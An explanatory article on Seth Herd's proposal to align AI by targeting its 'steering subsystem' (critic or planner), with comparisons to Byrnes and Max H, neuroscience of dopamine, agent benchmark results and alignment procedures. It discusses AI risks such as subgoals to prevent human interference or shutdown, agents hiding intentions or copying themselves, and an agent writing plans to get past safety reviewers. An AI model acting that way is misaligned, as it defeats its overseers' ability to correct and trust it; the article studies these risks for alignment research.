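# Seth Herd on aligning an AI through its steering subsystem

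## What does Herd mean by a steering subsystem?

In 2023, Seth Herd used the term "steering subsystem" to mean the part of a mind, whether a brain or a computer program, that most directly points the rest of it toward goals. The idea is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Only some parts of a system that perceives, remembers, predicts and acts determine what those abilities are used for, and Herd thinks alignment work should concentrate on those parts.

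Herd made the case on 29 September 2023 in a post on LessWrong, a forum used by alignment researchers. He wrote that steering subsystems make an AI more capable because a system that can represent a goal can also break a hard task into smaller ones. They make it more dangerous for the same reason, since one useful smaller task might be to stop humans from interfering. Herd expected developers to find the added capability hard to resist and to add steering subsystems to AI models that lacked them, including language models. The post's main claim is that these subsystems also have an upside, because aligning the part that steers should be "somewhat" simpler than aligning the whole system it steers.

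According to his LessWrong profile, Herd studied complex human thought for about 23 years using neural network models of the brain, and he now works on alignment as a research fellow at the Astera Institute. His main example of a steering subsystem is the critic, which both neuroscientists and machine learning researchers study.

### Reward, value, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, its surroundings change, and from time to time it receives a number called the reward. The rule that sets this number is the reward function. For chess, it can simply give plus one for a win, minus one for a loss, and zero until the game ends.

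Learning from reward is difficult because the reward can come long after the action responsible for it. A chess player who loses on move 60 may have made the fatal mistake on move 20, but the reward for move 20 was zero, the same as for every good move. Many reinforcement learning systems therefore contain two learned parts. The actor, also called the policy, chooses what to do. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state or action, and this estimate is called value. Being a queen ahead brings no reward, but it has a high value. Unlike reward, which comes from a fixed rule, value is a learned estimate and may be wrong.

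Herd gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for finding diamonds. The critic learns to assign high value to states that usually lead to diamonds, and the actor then gets credit for reaching those states, long before the agent finds a diamond. Separating the two roles adds little overhead, because engineers usually build actor and critic as two outputs of one network. A critic can also evaluate options before the agent acts, and a planner can work backward from an explicit goal. Herd considers these stronger kinds of steering, and he hesitates to call a critic that only trains the actor a steering subsystem at all.

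The critic learns from the gap between what it predicted and what happened next:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received and V is the critic's estimate of value. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. δ (delta) is the prediction error. When things go better than expected, δ is positive, so the critic raises its estimate for the current state a little and the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. When δ is negative, the critic lowers its estimate a little and the actor becomes less likely to repeat the action.

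Suppose a hungry mouse sees a red light and gets a pellet of food exactly three seconds later. The food is worth 1, and γ is 1, so the wait doesn't reduce its value. The moment before the light has a value of 0, because the mouse can't predict the light, and the moment after the food also has a value of 0.

| Stage | Error when the light comes on | Error when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, value of the light = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
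| After learning, value of the light = 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Food follows half the time, value of the light = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

At first the food is a complete surprise. Each surprise raises the value of the light by a fraction, until the light predicts the food perfectly and the food no longer produces an error. The error now occurs when the light comes on. When food follows the light only half the time, the estimate settles at 0.5, because the error of −0.5 when no food comes cancels the error of +0.5 when it does.

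Dopamine in animals' brains behaves roughly like δ in these experiments, including the half-sized responses when food follows half the time. Herd interprets the evidence to mean that the amygdala and some related areas below the cortex act as the critic, and that dopamine carries their output. The striatum, a structure involved in selecting actions, learns from the dopamine and belongs to the actor.

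The match with the mathematics is loose in at least one way that matters for alignment, because dopamine responses scale with recent experience. Four pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about four-tenths of that response in an animal that has recently had ten. Herd takes this to mean that humans are not maximizing any single quantity, since what counts as good for them depends on what they have experienced before.

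Herd also goes beyond the mouse experiments and hypothesizes that human values, in the everyday sense, are critic estimates too. When someone values freedom, the concept of freedom plays the same role as the red light. Brain imaging of people receiving money or social approval is consistent with this, but most of the precise data come from animals making predictions over a few seconds, and Herd admits that nobody has direct data on abstract thought. The hypothesis would appeal to someone working on alignment because, if it holds for a brain-like AI, the system's values are in one component with a fairly simple output. An engineer could read or change them there without untangling every habit the actor has learned.

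### One part of a steering system

Herd adapted his term from Max H's *Steering systems* (2023), another LessWrong post. For Max H, a steering system is a whole, running system that takes a set of available actions and a specification of outcomes, and chooses actions that lead toward those outcomes. For example, the chess program Stockfish steers toward checkmate at both level 1 and level 9, but is much better at getting there at level 9. A single piece of text from a language model is probably not a steering system in the real world, but a language model running in a loop with prompts and tools can be.

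Max H also sketches a hypothetical system in which a world modeler predicts what each action will lead to, an evaluation function scores the predicted worlds, and a planner picks the actions worth exploring. The system can steer only once a few lines of code join these parts into a search. Herd's term is narrower. In this design, it covers the evaluation function, which acts as a critic, and arguably the planner, but not the world modeler, which would hold a large share of the system's knowledge.

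Herd and Max H draw different conclusions from the fact that such systems have separable components. Herd sees a smaller target for alignment. Max H worries that components which are safe in isolation could become dangerous if someone adds a better world model or tries a bad evaluation function out of curiosity. If a system's goals are easy to set, someone can easily give it bad ones. I don't think Herd's thesis is meant to answer this worry, since it concerns how hard alignment is for developers who are trying to achieve it and offers no protection against other developers.

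### Byrnes's Steering Subsystem

Herd's term is easy to confuse with one used by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose alignment plan Herd endorses. Byrnes uses nearly the same words for something else. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his introduction to brain-like AGI safety, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that doesn't. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities; brain-like AGI would learn and decide by algorithms similar to the brain's.) The part that learns from scratch, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its output is useless at the start of life and becomes useful through experience. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is his Steering Subsystem.

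Evolution directly supplies the contents of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. It holds reflexes, such as a circuit that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark shape overhead, and it sends the reward signals that train everything else. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a human's might reward gaining status, which is a large part of why two broadly similar cortexes do such different things. In the chess example, the Steering Subsystem is the rule that awards plus one for a win, not the learned sense that a position looks promising.

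| Term | In the brain | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Max H's steering system | The whole person | The whole running agent |
| Herd's steering subsystem | Amygdala and related areas as critic; no settled location for goal-driven planning | Critic, or goal-driven planner |
| Byrnes's Learning Subsystem | Cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum | World model, actor and critic |
| Byrnes's Steering Subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Reward function and built-in reflexes |

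Herd's critic therefore falls inside Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, and Herd is not proposing to write alignment into Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. That would mean designing a better reward function, a research program that Byrnes prioritizes in his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. The critic still depends on the reward function, because it learns by predicting reward. Byrnes points out that if the game-playing program MuZero always received a reward of zero, it would keep making random moves forever.

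Herd's critic most closely resembles what Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor. Byrnes uses Thought Assessors to explain why people find debt and professional reputation highly motivating even though the hypothalamus and brainstem have no concept of either. They are learned circuits, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, and each uses the person's current thoughts to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might predict goosebumps and another crying. The one that matters most here predicts valence, an overall estimate of how good or bad the thought is.

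Herd says he uses "critic" roughly as Byrnes uses "thought assessor". He notes that Byrnes puts the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, on the assessing side, while the usual actor-critic account puts them on the acting side, and he regards this as a difference of terminology. That seems fair about the labels, but Byrnes's model also has a feature that a plain critic lacks. The Steering Subsystem can accept the learned estimate of valence or replace it with its own. If an animal is badly short of salt, for example, the subsystem can treat a thought that predicts salt as good even though the learned estimate marks it as bad. Anyone who edited the critic in an AI built this way would have to ask when the built-in circuitry would override the edit.

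Byrnes's division has some support from neuroscientists. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) try to explain why, in recent atlases of the mouse brain, the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons but deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of them. They propose that learning regions grow by adding more cells of the same few types, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding weights, while steering regions grow by adding new types, each suited to a particular job. We would expect this if evolution had to specify each drive and reflex separately. It is weaker evidence about the steering regions' role in reward, because many of those jobs, such as swallowing, would need specialized circuits whether or not the same regions also trained the cortex.

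An essay in Asterisk magazine also defends the division, but it relies partly on earlier cell-type work by Chen, so the two are not independent evidence. Its most interesting evidence for Herd's purposes comes from songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices, and its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorized version. This standard is learned, yet it drives the same kind of signal that food does. The essay nonetheless calls the details of Byrnes's theory far from validated.

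Some researchers have also long rejected the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among its probable opponents, and Randall O'Reilly, who ran the laboratory where Herd worked, among its likely supporters. Herd's proposal depends less on this dispute than Byrnes's neuroscience does. It needs an AI with a learned component that evaluates outcomes and guides what the system does, and Herd has said that such a design might be easier to align even if the human brain works differently.

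## How does steering direct behaviour, and what abilities does it add?

A component that evaluates outcomes can shape a system's habits during training and then have no part in its decisions, or it can take part in each decision. Herd describes three arrangements and thinks humans use all of them: acting from habit, looking ahead, and planning toward a chosen goal. He doesn't think any standard two-way split fits the brain's mechanisms, though his division resembles the familiar one between automatic and deliberate thinking. He regards agency as a matter of degree, with habit providing the least and chosen goals the most.

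To explain what the extra agency is, Herd quotes a definition from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022). An agent, under this definition, is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

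Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

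and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing right now succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and the mouse should choose left. How soon it does so depends on how it steers.

### Habit

In the simplest arrangement, the critic only trains the actor. The critic's estimates reinforced going right each of the many times the mouse did it, and the actor now produces that choice without evaluating anything. On the new ice, the mouse will keep going right until enough disappointments weaken the habit, or indefinitely if its training has ended.

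Herd's human example is opening the fridge to look for a snack as he walks past, even when he isn't hungry. He regards this use of a critic as a way to train a system that does some steering, rather than as a steering subsystem itself. The system doesn't compare outcomes when it acts.

The DeepMind definition supports Herd only in part. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent once training stops, but that the policy and its training process together form an agent. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone converted a heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The definition therefore separates systems that can still adapt from those that can't, and it groups a habit-driven mouse that is still learning with a mouse that plans.

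Habits can also become quite flexible. Herd says that after enough experience, he won't open the fridge when he is full, because he has learned that food is unrewarding in that state. Animal experiments show the same sensitivity in well-trained habits. Herd sees no definite limit to this flexibility, and thinks a system might learn to imitate a planner even if nobody designed one into it. That possibility complicates his thesis, because a planner hidden among the actor's habits would not be a separate part that engineers could align.

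### Look-ahead

A critic influences behavior more directly when it scores outcomes before the system acts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, explores possible sequences of moves, uses its critic to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move that leads to the best ones. These estimates let it stop searching before the end of the game. Training then teaches the actor to favor the moves selected through search, which improves both the actor's initial choices and later searches.

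Herd thinks people make some decisions by searching only a few steps ahead, using the critic's estimates to help discard unpromising branches. Part of his evidence is that dopamine seems to signal the value of whichever option an animal is considering. He adds that longer and more complex decisions have had much less testing.

A mouse that looks ahead can respond to the new ice as soon as it knows about it. It predicts that choosing right will usually take it left, where there is rarely any cheese, so it chooses left. The critic's scores for the two squares haven't changed, and the mouse needs no retraining. Herd therefore says that look-ahead ensures that a system meets the DeepMind definition, provided the system accurately represents what has changed.

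That condition matters if, for example, the ice stays as it was but the cheese moves to the left square. The mouse will keep going to the right square until experience corrects the high score its critic has learned for that square. Look-ahead lets a system adapt quickly when its actions lead to different outcomes, but it can be as slow as habit when the same outcomes become better or worse.

### Chosen goals

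People also pick a particular outcome and plan how to reach it. Herd's examples are going to a shop to buy a snack and starting a successful business. He distinguishes these goals from values. Someone may value independence for decades, meaning that the critic scores it highly whenever it comes up. Founding a business is a goal, a specific project that the person adopts and may later drop.

An explicit goal lets a system plan backward, so it can reach outcomes too distant to find by searching forward. AlphaZero searches forward from the current position, which works when a few moves are enough to tell good positions from bad ones. Founding a business takes thousands of actions, and someone who imagined every possible next action would never get there. Working backward, the founder can see that the business needs a product, developing the product requires money, and getting the money requires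 a meeting with a bank. The DeepMind definition doesn't distinguish systems that can plan this way from those that only look ahead, because it already counts a system with look-ahead as an agent.

Subgoals come almost automatically with this ability. The founder chooses "arrange a meeting with the bank" by the same process that chose "start a business", with the larger goal now part of the context. Herd expects this to matter most for hard technical problems, which can break down into hundreds of smaller ones about materials, manufacturing, costs and people. He conceded in 2023 that the experimental evidence was weak, since the tests that showed a benefit used toy problems designed to split easily into parts. He relies more on the fact that human engineers work this way.

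The same process can produce a subgoal that nobody wants, such as Herd's example, "prevent human interference". An AI tasked with keeping a business running could fail if someone switched it off, so preventing that would help it succeed. It would also help with almost any other goal. Kenton and colleagues mention acquiring resources and self-preservation as further subgoals of this kind. A system that works only from habit would have to resist by chance during training and be rewarded for it before it learned to do so. A planner can work out that resistance is useful without having tried it, using the same reasoning that makes it capable at other tasks.

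Herd described a second danger six months earlier, in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). He called it "terrifyingly dangerous" to let a system choose its own subgoals, because no clear line separates them from final goals, though in the same list he said it was also advantageous. The worry makes sense if a critic chooses the subgoals. A critic learns to assign a higher value to whatever tends to come before success, so a subgoal that has often been useful can keep a high value in situations where it no longer helps. Similarly, people who start saving money for a purpose sometimes keep saving after the purpose is gone.

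### Are human values critic estimates?

In the March 2023 post, Herd also hypothesized that human values are critic estimates. Under this hypothesis, small preferences are values too, such as wanting to finish one function in a computer program, though that value applies in far fewer contexts than valuing freedom does.

The evidence gets weaker as the values get more abstract. In experiments one step more abstract than those with mice and food, monkeys release dopamine when they are about to find out how much water they will get, even though finding out changes neither the odds nor the amount. Brain scans of people receiving money or social approval are less direct evidence, because the scanners measure blood oxygen rather than dopamine.

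Herd extrapolates from these results to the hypothesis that humans can treat almost anything as a source of reward. He notes that the neuroscientist Read Montague had already argued this in a popular book, which gives the hypothesis a respected supporter but no new data. Herd says that the results are consistent with his view but do not demonstrate it. They are also consistent with a rival view, that other parts of the brain settle what a person prefers and dopamine merely reflects the result. If that view is right, an engineer who edited the equivalent component in a brain-like AI would change only a readout of the AI's preference.

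Two commenters, whose names *Human preferences as RL critic values* doesn't show, pressed on this extrapolation.

The first commenter gave heroin as an example. It would strongly excite the commenter's reward system, yet the commenter doesn't prefer it. The refusal is a learned behavior, stored in the actor through a lifetime of experience. Someone who extracted only the reward circuitry from the commenter's brain would conclude that heroin was wonderful and would lack the information needed to learn the commenter's real values. The commenter added that early rewards have often evolved to lead an animal step by step toward useful habits, and they needn't resemble what the adult ends up caring about.

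Herd answered that the critic controls the refusal. When he considers heroin, he also predicts the life of an addict, and the critic scores that life as terrible. The same critic can reach different verdicts depending on which consequences the person thinks of. Suppose it gives the high a score of 10 and the addiction a score of −100. A person who imagines both gets −90 and refuses, while one who imagines only the high gets 10 and accepts.

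Herd's reply works against the objection as stated, because the commenter treats reward and value as the same thing. Reward circuitry responds when the drug arrives, while a critic scores the plan of taking it and can learn to score that plan badly. But the decision then depends on whether the person predicts addiction at all, which Herd says the actor probably governs. Someone who read only the critic would know how the person rates each outcome, but not which outcomes the person will consider. Herd accepts that the critic, the actor and the world model interact in complex ways, and that the actor's habits can generalize badly from what the critic taught it. His answer also assumes that a critic can give a very low score to an addiction the person has never experienced, and direct evidence for that kind of abstract evaluation is missing.

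The second objection, which Herd had partly anticipated, is that if the concept of freedom triggers dopamine, a person could enjoy the reward by sitting still and daydreaming about freedom. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through implanted wires. Herd proposed that the critic learns to tell imagining from planning. Rodents can learn that a red light predicts food except when a blue light is also on, and some sign that a person is only imagining might similarly cancel the prediction of reward.

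A commenter asked what this sign was, and doubted that such an open-ended critic could survive, since it would be too easy to short-circuit. The commenter preferred the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that built-in motives to share and cooperate give human values a fixed foundation. Even those motives could go wrong, as when cult members keep rewarding one another with approval, but the commenter expected such groups to collapse once they seriously conflicted with survival.

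Herd agreed with that last point and based his defense on it. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be very hungry in the evening. Someone who argues online about freedom for months and loses their job and all their money as a result may come to value both the arguing and the theories less. As for the missing sign, he suggested that imagined outcomes might produce weaker signals than real ones.

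The arithmetic in the red light example supports Herd's view. If the thought of freedom has a value of 1, the daydream starts with a prediction error of +1 and ends with an error of −1 when nothing follows, so the critic lowers its estimate. Daydreams shouldn't stay rewarding for long if real rewards keep correcting the critic. In an artificial system, engineers can also ensure that imagined outcomes never count as reward, which is how AlphaZero's look-ahead works.

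For humans, though, the defense may predict too much correction. If hunger and hardship reliably corrected the critic, people who go to prison for political freedom should come to value it less, but some value it no less afterward. Herd could reply that their comrades' approval keeps their estimate high, but that explanation relies heavily on built-in social reward, as the commenter suspected. Herd thinks such a reward probably exists, although he had found no hard evidence that it is innate, and he doesn't think the answer much affects how far the critic's associations can extend. It matters to anyone who hopes to copy human values, because an AI without the social reward might not keep the values that depend on it.

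### Language model agents since 2023

Herd claimed that steering adds ability, and he expected developers to keep building agents from language models because the gains might come quickly. Developers usually build such an agent by prompting a model to write a plan for a goal and then having it work through the steps, which Herd counted as planning toward a chosen goal. He made the forecast in September 2023, when he wrote that these agents showed promise in tasks such as playing Minecraft but had yet to do anything particularly impressive.

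They did come quickly. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and game development. The median project had taken a human professional 11.5 hours. An agent succeeded if evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

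The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered the later scores in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The scores came from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organizations behind the index. By July 2026, the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 16.1%.

| Reported | Agent | Projects completed | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Its own agent software |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Anthropic's Claude Cowork software |
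| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Reviewing agent, up to $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Reviewing agent, up to $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | Reviewing agent, up to $150 per project |

Progress continued after July. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, reports that Anthropic's newer models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer could check every step. Language model agents became far more capable, but we can't tell from the scores how much explicit goals contributed, because every agent in the table had one. Manus received a written brief for each project, just as later agents did, and still failed 97.5% of the time.

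Better models account for part of the rise. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed about a third more projects than GPT-5.5 with the same type of reviewing agent and the same spending limit. Many of the early failures also seem to reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of planning. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the 2025 deliverables had poor quality, including childlike drawings made of basic shapes. They found that 35.7% were incomplete, sometimes drastically, such as an 8-second video where the client had asked for 8 minutes. A deliverable could have both problems. Better planning might well have helped with the video, but it wouldn't give a model the skill to draw.

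The software around the models also changed, and one change resembles what Herd had in mind. In the July 2026 tests, a reviewing agent took the role of a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction until it found nothing more to fix or the money ran out. The reviewer was a second agent instructed to find faults, and unlike the critic in reinforcement learning, it hadn't learned to estimate future reward. But it did evaluate outcomes and redirect the work, and the Center for AI Safety credited it with turning larger budgets into better results. The models, budgets and software all changed at the same time, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the reviewer contributed.

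The October 2025 tests do include one case where the same model ran on different software. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. Both versions had the same goals. The difference is about four projects versus two, which is too few to conclude much.

A better test would give one model the same projects and the same budget, with and without an explicit plan. Even this might underestimate the effect of goals, because a capable model may plan without being told to. Herd observed in 2023 that language models, when suitably prompted, break problems down remarkably well without a separate steering subsystem. If training has since made them better at this, some of the steering now happens inside the model rather than in the software that developers put around it.

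## How would one align an agent through its steering subsystem?

Herd favors two procedures, one for reinforcement learning agents that have a critic and one for language model agents. In both, developers let the system learn a concept such as human flourishing during ordinary training, then make that concept its goal. He wrote in *Steering subsystems* that he expects only a "loose" match with human values from either procedure.

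### Editing the critic

The first procedure comes from Byrnes, who published it in 2023 as a plan for "mediocre" alignment of brain-like AGI. It was the least bad plan he knew, and the one he would suggest if someone released a dangerous brain-like algorithm the next day. He was aiming for a future much better than the present, though well short of the best possible. He said he didn't know whether the plan would achieve even that.

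Byrnes explains the idea with an analogy. Suppose a teenager hears the person she admires most say that the moon is wonderful, and the remark makes her a devoted fan of it. She gazes at the moon at night, collects moon-themed trading cards and volunteers when NASA wants astronauts to go there. If a supervillain planned to blow up the moon, she would try to stop him. She does all this without being taught each behavior, and in Byrnes's account the only change is that thoughts involving the moon now get a high value.

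One objection is that it is odd to value the moon, because it is neither a plan someone can carry out nor a state of the world someone can bring about. Byrnes replies that people constantly value things this way, and that thinking harder wouldn't necessarily stop them, since every chain of reasons ends in something that simply seems good or bad. He suspects that the brain's learning algorithm inherently attaches values to concepts, and that a brain-like AGI's algorithm might do the same.

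An engineer could then make the teenager's change directly in an AGI:

1. Train the agent until it has the concept of human flourishing, which it needs anyway to understand people who use the phrase.
2. Pause the training before the agent is capable enough to resist.
3. Evoke the concept, by telling the agent to think about human flourishing or by playing it a video in which someone uses the phrase.
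4. Record which units in the network are active.
5. Strengthen the connections from those units to the critic, so that the critic gives the concept a very high value.

Byrnes's simplified model, in which a plan's value is the weighted sum of the values of the concepts in it, can illustrate what the edit does. In an example with invented numbers, Plan A is mostly about human flourishing (weight 0.7) and partly about money (0.3). Plan B has a weight of 0.1 for human flourishing and 0.9 for money.

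| Critic's values | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit: flourishing 0.2, money 0.9 | 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41 | 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83 |
| After the edit: flourishing 10, money 0.9 | 7 + 0.27 = 7.27 | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 |

The agent switches from plan B to plan A, although nobody trained it on either plan. The edit would also change how the agent evaluates plans it hasn't thought of yet, which is much of the method's appeal.

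A plan to wipe out human flourishing also contains the concept of human flourishing, so a critic that only added up concepts might score it highly. Byrnes thinks a brain-like critic would treat the plan as a two-step thought in which the valued thing is first present and then absent. In the formula for prediction error, a fall in value from 10 to 0 gives an error of −10, so the thought would seem terrible. He says he is unsure of the details, which would need settling before anyone tried this.

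The connection to the critic is also essential. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude, without linking that pattern to anything like a critic. Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question and, when asked about its physical form, described itself as the bridge. The researchers changed what the model thought about, which is different from making it want the bridge to stay standing.

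### Finding the concept in time

The engineer in step 4 might record the wrong units. Suppose the recorded units represent "someone saying the words human flourishing", which is what the video showed. That concept now has a value of 10, while actual flourishing stays at 0.2. Plan A doesn't involve anyone saying the phrase, so it still scores 0.41. A plan to play recordings of the phrase in every city, with a weight of 0.9 on the phrase and 0.1 on money, scores 9 + 0.09 = 9.09.

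Byrnes accepts that this could happen. He would use interpretability methods to check what the units represent, by studying when they are active and what they connect to. The agent would also have to understand that the world is real and that videos aren't. Byrnes thinks that might take some training in a robot body, which could make the agent slower or more expensive to develop.

He is less worried that the agent would deceive itself into thinking that people were flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because that is a bad plan by her present values. A commenter pointed out that an agent would protect a mistaken concept for the same reason. If the agent's concept of the moon is already the paper circle, a proposal to make it care about a distant rock will also look like a bad plan, since the rock is harder to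 protect and, to the agent, isn't the moon. The commenter compared this to people who value harmony, understand it as avoiding arguments, and resist anyone who says that this avoidance makes harmony harder to reach. An engineer who edits in the wrong concept may therefore meet resistance when trying to replace it, so most of the checking has to happen before the agent runs freely.

Checking is harder still if the target is corrigibility, meaning that the agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Herd likes this target, but Byrnes sees a "first-person problem" with it. An engineer can evoke the concept of human flourishing by showing the agent videos of other people. To find the units for "I am being corrigible", the engineer has to identify when the agent is sincerely corrigible, and an agent that was only pretending would behave the same way. Videos of helpful people would evoke a concept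 of other people's conduct, and confusing that with the agent's own conduct could be disastrous. For example, it would be good for the agent to dislike being deceptive itself, but if it disliked deception by anybody, it might try to stop everyone from lying. Byrnes suggests looking for the way the agent represents itself, but he doesn't know how to solve the problem, which is one reason he used human flourishing as his example.

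In step 2, the engineer has to pause after the agent has learned the concept but before it might be able to hide its thoughts or make copies of itself. Byrnes hopes the agent will understand the concept well before it becomes dangerous. He suggests keeping the agent isolated, and perhaps training it at first only to predict what it observes, so that it learns concepts before it learns to act.

Herd is more confident about the pause. Deep networks have so far improved fairly predictably with training, so he expects developers to be able to stop at around human level. But developers can't use smooth overall progress to predict when a system will learn to conceal its intentions, which is the skill that matters here. The time they have to pause also depends on the alignment target. A system may understand "these people can switch you off" quite early, while an understanding of human flourishing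 that stays reliable in unfamiliar situations might require abilities that are already dangerous.

Byrnes also considered setting the value of everything except human flourishing to zero. A perfect planner could still function, since it would work out that recharging its battery eventually helps people flourish, but a real agent can't reason everything through from scratch each time and needs to find useful steps somewhat attractive in themselves. Byrnes therefore proposes letting the old values fade gradually while the agent learns to value whatever helps people flourish.

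This raises Herd's worry that no clear line separates subgoals from final goals. Byrnes answers that a step normally gets less value than the goal it serves, so flourishing should keep the highest value. But the agent may still choose a plan that mostly serves money. If the value of money in the example rises to 8 because money so often helps, plan A still beats plan B, by 9.4 to 8.2. But a third plan, with a weight of 0.7 on flourishing and 0.3 on tedious paperwork, which has a value of zero, scores only 7. The agent prefers plan B to this one, even though plan B is nearly all about money and flourishing is still the concept with the highest value. Byrnes concedes that something like this could happen, and hopes only that the agent's regard for flourishing won't disappear entirely.

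At the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he still listed this kind of editing as one of his two general approaches to alignment, the other being to redesign the reward function.

### Stating the goal in words

A language model agent usually has no critic to edit, but it has a written goal. Developers can put an alignment goal at the top of the agent's instructions, above its task. Herd suggests corrigibility as the alignment goal. In January 2024, he wouldn't have trusted language models to understand human flourishing in every context, but he thought they understood a goal such as making sure a certain team could shut them down. If the agent keeps to that goal, its developers can correct their other mistakes later.

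Herd has since come to treat instruction-following as the way to get corrigibility, because developers can instruct an obedient agent to help them find and fix its faults. He wrote in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (May 2025) that he thought this kind of alignment would be harder than he had believed, but that developers were more likely to try it.

Stating a goal doesn't ensure that the agent's plans serve it, so Herd adds a review before the agent acts:

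1. The agent writes a plan for the task.
2. A fresh copy of the language model, which hasn't seen the reasoning behind the plan, looks for ways it could fail and for its worst side effects.
3. Other fresh copies estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and ordinary software averages their estimates.
4. If a risk is too high, the agent revises the plan or asks a human.

The reviewers are fresh copies because a language model can slip into playing a villain. Its training data include many stories in which a character who seemed good turns out to be evil. A copy that starts with only the plan is less likely to be playing the same part.

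Herd cites the study Tree of Thoughts as evidence that this sort of structure works. In it, GPT-4 proposed several next steps in an arithmetic puzzle and evaluated them before going on, and its success rate rose from 4% to 74%. This suggests that a model can catch errors in its own proposals if the software prompts it to check them. But each proposal in the puzzle was an honest attempt to solve it, while a safety review may have to catch an unsafe plan from a model that is trying to get it approved.

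Such an author could describe its plan as very safe and beneficial, which might bias a reviewer that reads the description. Developers could make the problem worse by training the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, since it would then learn to write plans that pass. Herd told a commenter that he meant the review only to guide decisions. The commenter doubted that developers would stick to this, because continuous reinforcement learning would make an agent so much more capable. By June 2026, in *My research agenda and work*, Herd conceded that aligning a model by prompting it sounded "laughably weak", and that a highly intelligent model could probably get around the review. He still expected developers to use both alongside other methods.

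### Choosing a goal or building one

In January 2024, Herd grouped the two procedures under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge" and added a third. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had proposed it in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". It applies to a network that has developed its own general method of searching for plans during training. With good enough interpretability tools, engineers would find that search process, find the network's concept for the goal they wanted, and connect the two. Wentworth would repeat this during training, starting when the search was only partly formed, so that a misaligned system didn't emerge first. That would ease the timing problem, but engineers would need good tools much earlier.

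Herd contrasts all three with the usual approach of building a goal by reward, in which developers repeatedly reward good behavior and hope the system comes to want what they had in mind. He compares it to teaching an alien what kindness is without a shared language. You could show the alien many scenes of people helping one another, and it might conclude that you meant charity with a hint of contempt. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it was thinking about kindness and signal "that!". If it already knew some English, you could say "kindness" and explain further.

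Herd prefers selection mainly because examples are always compatible with several goals, and the agent may settle on the wrong one. A system that has learned to predict large amounts of text already has concepts shaped by far more information than a reward can supply. Its predictions are tested against every detail of the text that follows, while a reward is a single number. When a commenter asked, Herd admitted that he knew of no rigorous comparison of the two ways of learning.

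He also argues that the alignment tax is low, meaning that the methods need few extra resources and sacrifice little performance. They apply to kinds of AI that developers are already building. Editing a critic takes little work compared with training the agent, and an agent that reviews its plans to see whether they will work can check them for safety at the same time. In *System 2 alignment*, he calls such measures "almost free" in development effort. This matters because developers in a race may skip measures that need a lot of resources. The estimate seems fair for the edit and the review, but it leaves out much of the work of confirming that the engineers found the right concept, which for Byrnes's plan could include a robot body.

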